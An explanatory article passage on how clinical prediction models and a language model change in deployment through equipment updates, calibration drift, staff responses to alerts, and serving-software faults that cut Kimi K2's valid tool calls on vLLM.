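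Their survey of 497 UK mammography machines indicates how many changes hospitals would need to track. Each of the seven models had two to seven software versions in use, and the Selenia Dimensions had seven. Tracking version numbers alone is not enough, because some updates don't affect images and settings can change without an update. A useful notice from an equipment supplier would therefore state which machines will change, when, and how the change will affect contrast, dose and image processing.

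Hospitals can also check image headers automatically, although headers are sometimes incomplete or wrong. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the alerts for new scanner models at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms. The clinic's staff discovered one unannounced change when an algorithm's weekly count of scans dropped to zero. Someone had renamed a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. Mia's problem would have been harder to spot, because the images kept arriving and Mia kept returning plausible scores.

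Guidance for pathology, where models read scanned tissue slides, is more specific. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) advise laboratories to assess every scanner or software change and, if warranted, revalidate the model before switching it back on. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends processing some slides on both the old and new systems and comparing the results.

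Breast screening services can't X-ray women twice just to test software, because of the radiation. In principle, they could process the same raw images with the old and new versions, if the manufacturer made both available, but few hospitals archive raw images, according to Mackenzie and colleagues. A hospital that kept them could measure how much an upgrade changes the model's scores without waiting for cancer diagnoses. It would still need those diagnoses to find out whether the model had become worse at detecting cancer.

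## Four unchanged hospital models followed for up to two years

The problems in Michigan began when COVID-19 arrived, and those in Grampian began when the X-ray machines got new software. A model's results can also decline gradually, without a single event as the cause. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models in routine use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed their weights, input definitions, thresholds or intended use. All four had met their acceptance criteria before release and performed worse afterwards.

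### What the models predicted

| Model | Outcome | Predictions | Share with the outcome | Label delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 8.7–9.1% | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | Sepsis within 6–12 hours | 410,000 | 6.4–7.0% | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis | Confirmed diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 96,000 | 14.2–14.8% | 2–8 weeks |
| Imaging | Adverse outcome within 30 days, based on CT or MRI scans | 68,000 | 11.5–12.0% | 7–30 days |

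The deterioration model produced a list of high-risk patients for ward teams to review, and the sepsis model sent alerts in real time. The other two showed their results to outpatient specialists and radiologists without interrupting them.

A hospital can check whether a deterioration warning was right within days, but may wait two months for a confirmed diagnosis. For the imaging model, delays under 30 days are possible only for patients who had an adverse outcome, because the hospital must wait the full 30 days to be sure that a patient had none.

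Kopanitsa excluded models retrained or given new thresholds during the study, which keeps deliberate changes out of the comparison. This also excludes any model whose staff noticed a problem and fixed it, so the results show what can happen when nobody intervenes.

### Calibration usually moved first

Each cell below gives three values: the result at validation, the result in the first six months of use and the result after that.

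| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| Imaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

The deterioration and sepsis models lost calibration before they lost discrimination. In the first six months, their calibration slopes fell by 0.13, too much to attribute to chance, while their AUROCs fell by only 0.01, which could be chance. The diagnosis model showed a milder version of the same pattern, and its AUROC never clearly fell.

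The imaging model doesn't fit Kopanitsa's conclusion that calibration fails first. It had the smallest loss of calibration slope and the largest loss of AUROC, which rescaling its probabilities would not fix because the model's ranking would stay the same. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the evidence of change in the first six months is about as strong for its discrimination as for its calibration.

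Some of the early decline may have been present from the first day of use rather than developing over time. Kopanitsa repeated the comparison using different periods as early use. Averaged over the four models, the slope was 0.08 below its validation level in the first three months, 0.11 in the first six and 0.14 in the first nine. If the slope had started at its validation level and fallen steadily, the six-month figure would be double the three-month one. The figures instead fit a slope that was already about 0.05 lower on the first day and then fell by about 0.02 a month.

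A sudden drop at the start could come from the switch to live data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), about a model for hospital infections at the University of Michigan, distinguishes "temporal shift", which comes from changes in patients and clinical routines, from "infrastructure shift". Infrastructure shift refers to differences between the data pipeline researchers use for stored records and the one that feeds the model in real time. A model may do well on records that staff have had weeks to complete and worse on the incomplete records available during care.

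### What a slope of 0.71 means for a patient

A calibration slope below 1 means that a model's predictions are too extreme. Patients with high predicted risks are safer than the model suggests, relative to other patients, and those with low predicted risks are less safe. To turn the deterioration model's later figures into risks, suppose that Kopanitsa estimated the slope and intercept together and that a straight line describes the relation well. Then:

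*log-odds of observed risk = −0.36 + 0.71 × log-odds of predicted risk*

A predicted risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, which the formula converts to −1.92, an observed risk of 12.8%. A predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an observed risk of 41%. Predicted and observed risk are equal at about 22%, and below that the model underestimates the risk. Only about 9% of predictions preceded a transfer to intensive care, so most predicted risks were probably below 22%.

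However, statisticians often estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, to compare the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. *Perioperative risk scores* describes this measure, called calibration-in-the-large, which is negative when predictions are too high on average. If −0.36 was calculated this way, a fairly typical patient with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk of about 7%, not 13%.

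Kopanitsa does not state which method produced the intercepts. The figures therefore show that the deterioration model's probabilities became unreliable, but not whether they were too high or too low for most patients. Ward teams would need to know this before changing a threshold, and could find out from a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk across the whole range.

### Missing and late data

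Kopanitsa then looked for signals that changed along with calibration. Some described the patients, such as their demographics and how common the outcome was. Others were telemetry, such as the share of expected inputs missing when the model ran, how late the data arrived and which features were available. For each model, a regression estimated how strongly each signal was associated with the calibration slope from one period to the next.

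Telemetry was more strongly associated with the decline than demographics were. For the deterioration model, the standardised coefficient for missing inputs was −0.42, meaning that the calibration slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs were one standard deviation higher. The coefficient for late data was −0.35. The coefficient for demographics was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, and it was similarly small for the other three models. For the imaging model, the strongest association was with changes in feature availability, at −0.37.

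Missing inputs are a plausible explanation for a calibration slope below 1. In the deterioration and sepsis models, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and parts of the record that staff had not yet filled in. If a model uses an old or default value in place of a new result, its scores may be as spread out as before but contain less information about the patient. Observed risks would then lie closer to the average than predicted risks, which would bring the slope below 1.

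Telemetry is attractive as an early warning because a hospital can read it the same day, while outcomes arrive late. The hospital would still have had enough outcomes to check calibration every month. Even the imaging model, at its average volume, would have produced more than 300 cases a month, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites rules of thumb that call for 100 to 200 cases to validate a model. Kopanitsa recommends using telemetry to trigger an investigation and outcomes to confirm the problem.

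### What the regression cannot show

This association doesn't show that missing data caused the decline. Staff on a crowded ward may record vital signs late while also admitting sicker patients, and a new records system may change the timing and meaning of entries. Demographics are also a crude measure of patients, because two groups with the same mix of ages and sexes can differ greatly in how ill they are.

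Missing inputs rose over the study while calibration worsened, but any two series that move steadily in one direction will appear related. Kopanitsa's general model includes a term for time, but this removes only a straight-line trend. Kopanitsa also found that telemetry was associated with performance one or two periods later. An early warning signal should show this association, but two unrelated trends could also produce it, because last month's value is usually close to this month's.

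The data were also sparse. If each period was a month, each model's regression had at most 24 data points for up to six signals, and the published confidence intervals look narrow for so little data.

Missing inputs were a weaker signal for the diagnosis and imaging models, with coefficients only about half as large as the deterioration model's. Outcomes for these two models took weeks, so a hospital would most need an early warning for them. Changes in feature availability were, however, a strong signal for the imaging model. The coefficients published for each model also concern the calibration slope, while the imaging model's main problem was its AUROC. Kopanitsa did not test telemetry as an alarm, with a set trigger and a count of false alarms.

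Kopanitsa does not report a more direct test, which is possible because many late inputs do eventually arrive. A hospital could run the frozen model again on the same patients with the complete data. If the calibration slope returned to about 1, late data would be the likely cause, but if it stayed near 0.7, the hospital would have to look for another cause.

### Longer records from other hospitals

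Kopanitsa is the study's only author, the models are anonymous and the data are not public, so outsiders can't match the declines to known events at the organisation. Clinicians preventing the predicted events may also explain part of any over-prediction, although the outcome rates barely changed. Kopanitsa warns against treating the size of the declines as universal. Judging whether calibration usually fails before discrimination therefore requires evidence from elsewhere, which is plentiful.

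Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, developed seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients already in hospital. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested each one on admissions from the next nine years. All seven could still rank patients by risk, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but all came to overestimate the risk. The overestimate grew over time for the regression models and stayed small for a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

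The overestimate seems to have grown mainly because kidney injury became less common. Its incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to Van Calster and colleagues. If nothing else had changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% would then have had a true risk of about 8%. Davis and colleagues found that changes in the rate of kidney injury were strongly linked to the growing overestimate. Changes in how well particular patient characteristics predicted kidney injury coincided with the differences between types of model.

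The researchers built these models from old records, so no clinician had acted on the predictions and the models can't have prevented the injuries they predicted. The result also qualifies Kopanitsa's finding about patients and telemetry. In Kopanitsa's study, outcome rates moved by less than a percentage point, and in the regressions they had a modest association with calibration for the deterioration and sepsis models but no clear one for the other two. In the veterans' hospitals, the injury rate fell by about a fifth over nine years, which had a large effect on calibration.

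Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also found that models predicting death within 30 days of admission kept a steady ranking while their calibration worsened. One type of regression was about as stable as the random forest, so a hospital can't assume that a neural network will be more stable than a regression.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is an even clearer example. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The predicted rate therefore went from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times, yet the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating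 on older patients, more of whom had recently had a heart attack, but fewer patients died because surgery and anaesthesia had improved.

### Why 91% is not a failure rate for medical AI

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report that performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. They trained four standard types of model on a year of data at a time, simulated deployments at random dates and measured how the error grew as the model aged. All the models predicted well at first, and the researchers chose datasets without abrupt changes.

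The 91% figure is a poor guide to how often medical AI fails, because few of the data came from medicine. Of the 32 datasets, 15 concerned flight delays at airports, 11 share prices and two the weather in Basel. The other four concerned waiting times for examinations at outpatient facilities, so none of the models predicted a disease. The combinations were also not independent, since share prices tend to move together and the same airlines and storms affect different airports. Some types of model are also poorly suited to some of the tasks. For example, a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price higher than any in that data.

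Vela and colleagues also set no minimum amount of deterioration for a combination to count, so the 91% could include small increases in error as well as complete breakdowns. The error in one set of predictions of hospital waiting times stayed almost the same for several years, although the patient data drifted. On the same weather data, one type of regression stayed accurate while a neural network began to fail after a year. The researchers conclude that changes in the data alone can't explain model failures or show when a model needs retraining. Telemetry that tracks only inputs will therefore sometimes raise an alarm when the model is working well.

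Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) got a much lower figure on a question closer to medicine in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. They used claims data, mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 diagnoses, procedures and abnormal test results. For each year from 2015 to 2020 with enough data, they compared a model trained on the previous year's data with one trained on the current year's, testing both on current patients. They counted a shift only if the newer model was better by a margin that was statistically significant and above a minimum size. Across all patients, this happened in 9.7% of 1,010 comparisons.

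Ji and colleagues also had an algorithm search for groups of patients for whom the older model did worse, and it found one in 93.0% of comparisons. Because the algorithm was designed to find such groups, this figure doesn't mean that most patients received worse predictions. But it shows that a good overall result doesn't rule out a problem for some patients. Neither percentage is a failure rate, because Ji and colleagues tested whether a new model would do better after one year, and an old model can fall behind a new one without getting worse.

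### Models that stayed stable

Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland. Four models that predicted deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year before their performance gradually declined.

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined six models at two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. At each hospital, one model predicted sepsis, one delirium and one acute kidney injury. The researchers trained the models on earlier records and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly from year to year, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models at the community hospital and slightly for the sepsis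 model at the specialist centre, but not for either kidney injury model.

This is good evidence that decline is not inevitable, though the test was easier than live use. The researchers scored patients at the end of their stay, when the record was complete, so data entered late could do little harm. As with the Epic model, scores from late in a stay can also reflect what doctors have already discovered. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus HealthCare, a medical software company, and were testing their own models.

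The researchers also concluded that the models remained equally useful for decisions. They measured usefulness as the benefit of correct alerts minus a penalty for false ones, which depends on the alert threshold. At the community hospital, the sepsis threshold was a predicted risk of about 2.7%, which makes one correct alert worth about 36 false ones. Even a large increase in false alerts therefore barely affects the result.

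The share of the community hospital's patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis did not become more common. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it probably happened because patients' records contained more observations each year. If the hospital had been using the model, staff would have received 45% more sepsis alerts in 2021 than in 2018 for the same number of patients. Records also grew longer at the specialist centre, but the alert rate there stayed at about 13%.

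## When acting on a prediction changes outcomes and users

The models that researchers tested on old records from German and veterans' hospitals never influenced anyone's care. In routine use, staff act on a model's predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes it predicts. Using the model can also lead staff to search less carefully themselves or stop responding to alerts. Both effects can occur while the weights, the patients and the data feeds stay the same.

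### How a correct warning comes to look like a false alarm

Suppose a frozen model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients and correctly estimates that each has a 40% risk of a serious complication. The other 900 patients each have a 5% risk. Treatment halves the risk, and staff give it only to flagged patients.

| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Complications predicted among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 40 |
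| Complications observed among them | 40 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that seem correct | 40% | 20% |
| Complications among the other 900 patients | 45 | 45 |
| Share of all complications that the model flagged | 47% | 31% |
| Share of unflagged patients with no complication | 95% | 95% |

Because treatment prevented 20 complications, the model now seems to predict twice as many as occur. The 20 protected patients appear as false alarms in the hospital's records, because nobody can tell them apart from the 60 who would have been fine anyway.

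This is an example of performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it concerns, usually because people act on it. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, note that performative prediction changes the data a hospital later collects, so the model's original training data no longer match them. It is therefore a form of concept shift caused by the model's own use. A prediction is self-defeating if acting on it makes the outcome less likely, as here, and self-fulfilling if doing so makes the outcome more likely.

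Retraining on the new records could remove a useful warning. Suppose the alert threshold is a 30% risk. A retrained model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 100 flagged ones and stop flagging them. If staff then stopped treating such patients, 40 in every 100 would again have complications. The 20% estimate is accurate for patients who get the treatment, but staff deciding whom to treat need to know the risk without it. Fosset and colleagues describe the same problem for sepsis, where early treatment saves high-risk patients and a retrained model wrongly predicts that such patients are safe.

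### A simulation with 130,000 intensive care admissions

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, estimated how large these effects could be. They used records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. To simulate a useful model, they changed the recorded outcome for a set percentage of its correct warnings, for example from death to survival. They set each alert threshold to catch 90% of cases, so there were many false alarms even at the start.

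| Scenario | Model affected | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retraining a model that predicts death, after its warnings have prevented some deaths | Retrained | With 5% of correct warnings preventing a death, one retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 |
| 2. Training a model to predict death, after a kidney injury model has already changed care | New | Specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 with 5% of the kidney model's correct warnings preventing an injury, and to 0.54 with 50% |
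| 3. Using a kidney injury model and a death model at the same time | Frozen | With staff acting on 75% of correct warnings, "effective accuracy" fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death |

The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published the final version in October 2023. That version gives the losses relative to the starting values, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. The retrained model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the new model lost 8% to 15%, and the two frozen models lost 1% to 28% of their effective accuracy.

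The first scenario shows that even a modestly useful model can spoil its own training data. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and to 0.41 when 50% did, so the damage grew less than proportionally with the model's success. Some of the loss may have had another cause, because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff would neglect some patients the model had correctly cleared, and changed the outcome for 1% of them.

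In the second scenario, the damage spread because one illness can lead to another. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented an injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a team that checked ranking alone might have missed the damage.

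Only the third scenario concerns frozen models. Once staff acted on one model's prediction, the simulation treated the patient's condition as changed and the other model's existing prediction as invalid. Effective accuracy counts only predictions that are both valid and correct. At the 75% rate, 5,841 kidney predictions and 6,962 death predictions became invalid, equal to 25% and 30% of the 23,053 predictions. Effective accuracy fell by 25% and 28%, mostly because the simulation had ruled these predictions out of date. The losses therefore do not show that the frozen models made more errors on fresh data.

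The scenario still identifies a practical risk of staff acting on a score calculated before another model's warning changed the patient's treatment. Vaid and colleagues advise hospitals to recalculate all relevant predictions after every such change, and say that calculating them in batches every few hours could be harmful. When staff acted on only 10% of correct warnings, fewer than 1% of predictions became invalid, so the risk depends heavily on how often staff act on warnings.

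### Telling success from decay

A frozen model's measured accuracy can also fall when treatment prevents the outcomes it predicts. *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (Ansari, Baur, Singh and Admon, 2025) made this argument, and *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) extended it by simulating extra treatment for patients flagged by a published model that uses electronic health records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, although the model's true performance had not changed.

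An AUROC of 0.24 is far worse than chance. It arises only when staff treat nearly every flagged patient and treatment nearly always works, so that most of the remaining events are in patients the model ranked as low-risk. A real hospital would see a milder fall, which would be harder to distinguish from genuine decay. If it mistook the fall for decay, it might retrain or abandon a model that was preventing harm.

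The most direct remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger patients once alerts have become part of standard care. The sample would also be small. If the hospital in the earlier example withheld 5% of its alerts, it would learn the untreated outcomes of only five flagged patients for every 1,000 patients. About two of the five would have a complication, and treatment would have prevented one of those complications.

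Another option is to add treatment to the model as an input. This works only if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded data are otherwise alike, which is rarely true. Doctors tend to treat patients who look sicker, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk. It would then raise its risk estimate for treated patients even though treatment had lowered their actual risk.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the model's alerts prevented and add them back:

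*true share of correct alerts = observed share + (fall in the overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)*

In the example, the alerts reduced the overall complication rate from 8.5% to 6.5%, a fall of 2 percentage points, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The true share is therefore 20% + (2% ÷ 10%), or 40%. A real hospital can't observe what the complication rate would have been without the model, so it has to estimate the fall from how well the treatment works and how many more patients now receive it. If it estimated that treating 100 flagged patients prevents 15 complications instead of 20, its estimate of the true share would be 35%.

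The correction recovered the true figures in simulations, but it assumes that the hospital has accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, which nobody can test. The correction also creates an ethical problem, because a hospital that assumes a large enough treatment effect can explain away a model's real failures. So far it handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it would need adapting for a system like the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient many times.

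A hospital could also judge the care that follows an alert, for example by recording how soon staff reviewed the patient and whether they changed the treatment. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking when and how predictions influence care, because most other remedies need this information. But a quick response only shows that staff followed the alert, which may have been wrong. If managers judge staff on their response rate, staff may also give patients treatment they don't need.

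Patients' outcomes matter more than staff responses, but they are an ambiguous measure of the model. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail to improve because staff distrust an accurate model or have no effective treatment to offer. Outcomes may also improve because of the season or another change in practice.

The share of unflagged patients with no complication, shown in the last row of the table, stays at 95%. Ansari and colleagues prove that this measure is unaffected if the model influences care only through its alerts. A hospital can then still check whether unflagged patients are becoming less safe, even when it can't tell which alerts were false. The condition fails if staff pay less attention to patients without an alert.

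### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A model's AUROC can also stay the same, or even improve, while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

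Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When all of them receive radiotherapy, 40 in the first group and 70 in the second survive for six months. Without it, only 20 in the first group survive, but still 70 in the second. Under the new policy, 20 fewer patients therefore survive for six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

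Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. They proved that such a model can be harmful and that high accuracy in earlier tests doesn't rule out that harm. In numerical experiments, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effect was not extreme. Other policies helped patients but lowered the AUROC, as in the example of the 100 flagged patients.

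Checking calibration would at least show that something had changed in the radiotherapy case, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either no patient's treatment changed, or the changes had no effect on the patients who received them. Steady calibration is therefore not always a good sign for a model meant to change treatment.

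These proofs cover a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature of each patient. Most hospital models are more complicated, so the proofs show what can happen but not how often. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour testing whether a model helps by randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial measures the benefit directly, so nobody has to judge whether each prediction was right.

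### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

Doctors who are used to working with a model may also perform differently without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps, or growths, on the screen during a bowel examination. As part of a separate randomised trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

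The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. They compared 795 from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. But advanced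 adenomas were rare, so a modest change would have been hard to detect.

Romańczyk suggested that over-reliance on AI explained part of the fall, according to Fortune (2025). The study's design can't establish this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that because the study compared two three-month periods in one country, the fall could also reflect the season, a longer trend or a change in patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

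Workload is another possible cause. Even with some procedures excluded, the study counted 1,382 colonoscopies after the software arrived, including AI-assisted ones, up from 795 before. Busier doctors may find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI.

If the decline was real, it would also affect trials that compare AI days with non-AI days. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the software arrived, and now find them in 28% with it and 22% without it. The trial would show a benefit of 6 percentage points, although patients were no better off than before.

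A larger study in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a different detection product. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
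|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed from its starting rate by more than chance could explain. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is still possible. Of the seven less experienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and the group as a whole had gained many months of practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

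The two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. On this evidence, deskilling is a plausible risk that hospitals should check for, but not an established effect of using AI.

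### Over-reliance and ignored alerts

Staff can rely too much on a model. Fosset and colleagues describe automation bias as accepting an inaccurate prediction simply because a machine produced it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that provides some evidence of how this might begin in colonoscopy. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used detection software. They may have been searching less of the image themselves, although the software may also have helped them find polyps efficiently.

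Users can also respond too little. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use the software effectively, and note that doctors have found its sound signal disturbing and its false markings tiring. The doctors may also have had less to gain from the software. The study did not record how often they dismissed a correct marking, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. The evidence that Michigan's sepsis alerts caused alert fatigue is also indirect.

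Ignored alerts can make a model look better. Suppose staff in the earlier example start treating only half of the 100 flagged patients. Complications among flagged patients rise from 20 to 30, so the hospital loses half the benefit. But the share of alerts that seem correct also rises, from 20% to 30%. A hospital that tracked only this figure would conclude that the model had improved.

Over-reliance on a model can make it look less accurate. If staff watched unflagged patients less closely and complications among them rose from 45 to 60, the model would seem to miss more cases, even though its scores were as good as before. Retraining would not restore the staff's attention. To find the cause, the hospital would need to know how often staff checked patients without an alert and how they responded to patients with one.

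## Kimi K2: the same open weights on different serving software

The hospital models' results changed because patients, equipment or staff changed. A language model can also behave differently because of the software that runs it, even when it receives the same request. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a well-documented case. On 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, which are structured instructions to another program, such as a search engine. When an engineer ran the same published weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, the model produced only 218 valid tool calls.

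### From request to answer

Serving software turns a conversation into an answer in five steps.

| Step | What it does | How it can alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Joins the instructions, the conversation and the list of tools into one text, with markers for who is speaking | If a marker is missing, the model may continue the user's text instead of replying |
| Tokens | Splits the text into word fragments, called tokens, and gives each a number | A different split gives the model a different input |
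| Weights | Calculate a probability for every possible next token | Rounding can change which token comes first |
| Sampling settings | Determine how the software picks one token | Looser settings let through more unlikely tokens |
| Output parser | Separates ordinary text from tool calls and passes the calls on | A strict parser can discard a usable call |

To generate each token, the software applies the weights, samples a token and adds it to the text so far. One different token early on can therefore lead to a different answer.

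The main sampling setting is the temperature, *T*. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the software picks that token with probability

*p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)*

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At zero, the software always picks the more likely token. A second setting, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens that together account for, say, 95% of the probability and discards the rest. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before answering.

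### Three faults on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the engineer traced the missing tool calls. Most were calls the model never attempted. On Moonshot's service it attempted 1,286 calls, all of them valid. On vLLM it attempted only 248, of which 30 were invalid, and it ended far more requests with ordinary text.

The main fault was in the chat template. Kimi's template takes an optional argument that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the arguments that a template function lists by name, and Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM dropped the argument without an error message, so the prompt stopped after the user's message and the model often just carried on writing. The engineer found this by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text through a lower-level interface, which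 eliminated most of the failures.

Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls. These calls often have an empty text field, which vLLM converted into a list containing one empty piece of text. The template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list into the prompt as code.

The third fault was in the output parser. Kimi's format requires an identifier such as "functions.search:2" for each call, but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", typically after a similar identifier from another system had appeared earlier in the conversation. The parser discarded any call whose identifier had no full stop. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the conversation reaches the model.

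Moonshot repaired the template and its settings file, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM's code. Nobody changed the weights. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K2 before the repair and never updated the template still has the fault, and checking the weights file would not reveal it because the weights are correct.

### After the repair

The engineer's results table lists 1,325 attempted calls after the repair, 1,007 valid and 318 invalid, but the accompanying text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, where the test is published, also lists 1,007 out of 1,325 for vLLM in results dated 15 November 2025, so 1,007 is better supported. The 971 figure may come from a separate run. By either count, the number of valid calls more than quadrupled.

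The model now called tools at about the right times. Its choices matched those on Moonshot's service with an F1 score of 83.6%. Sampling is random, so even Moonshot's service doesn't match itself perfectly. Over repeated runs it averaged 84%, with a low of 82.7%.

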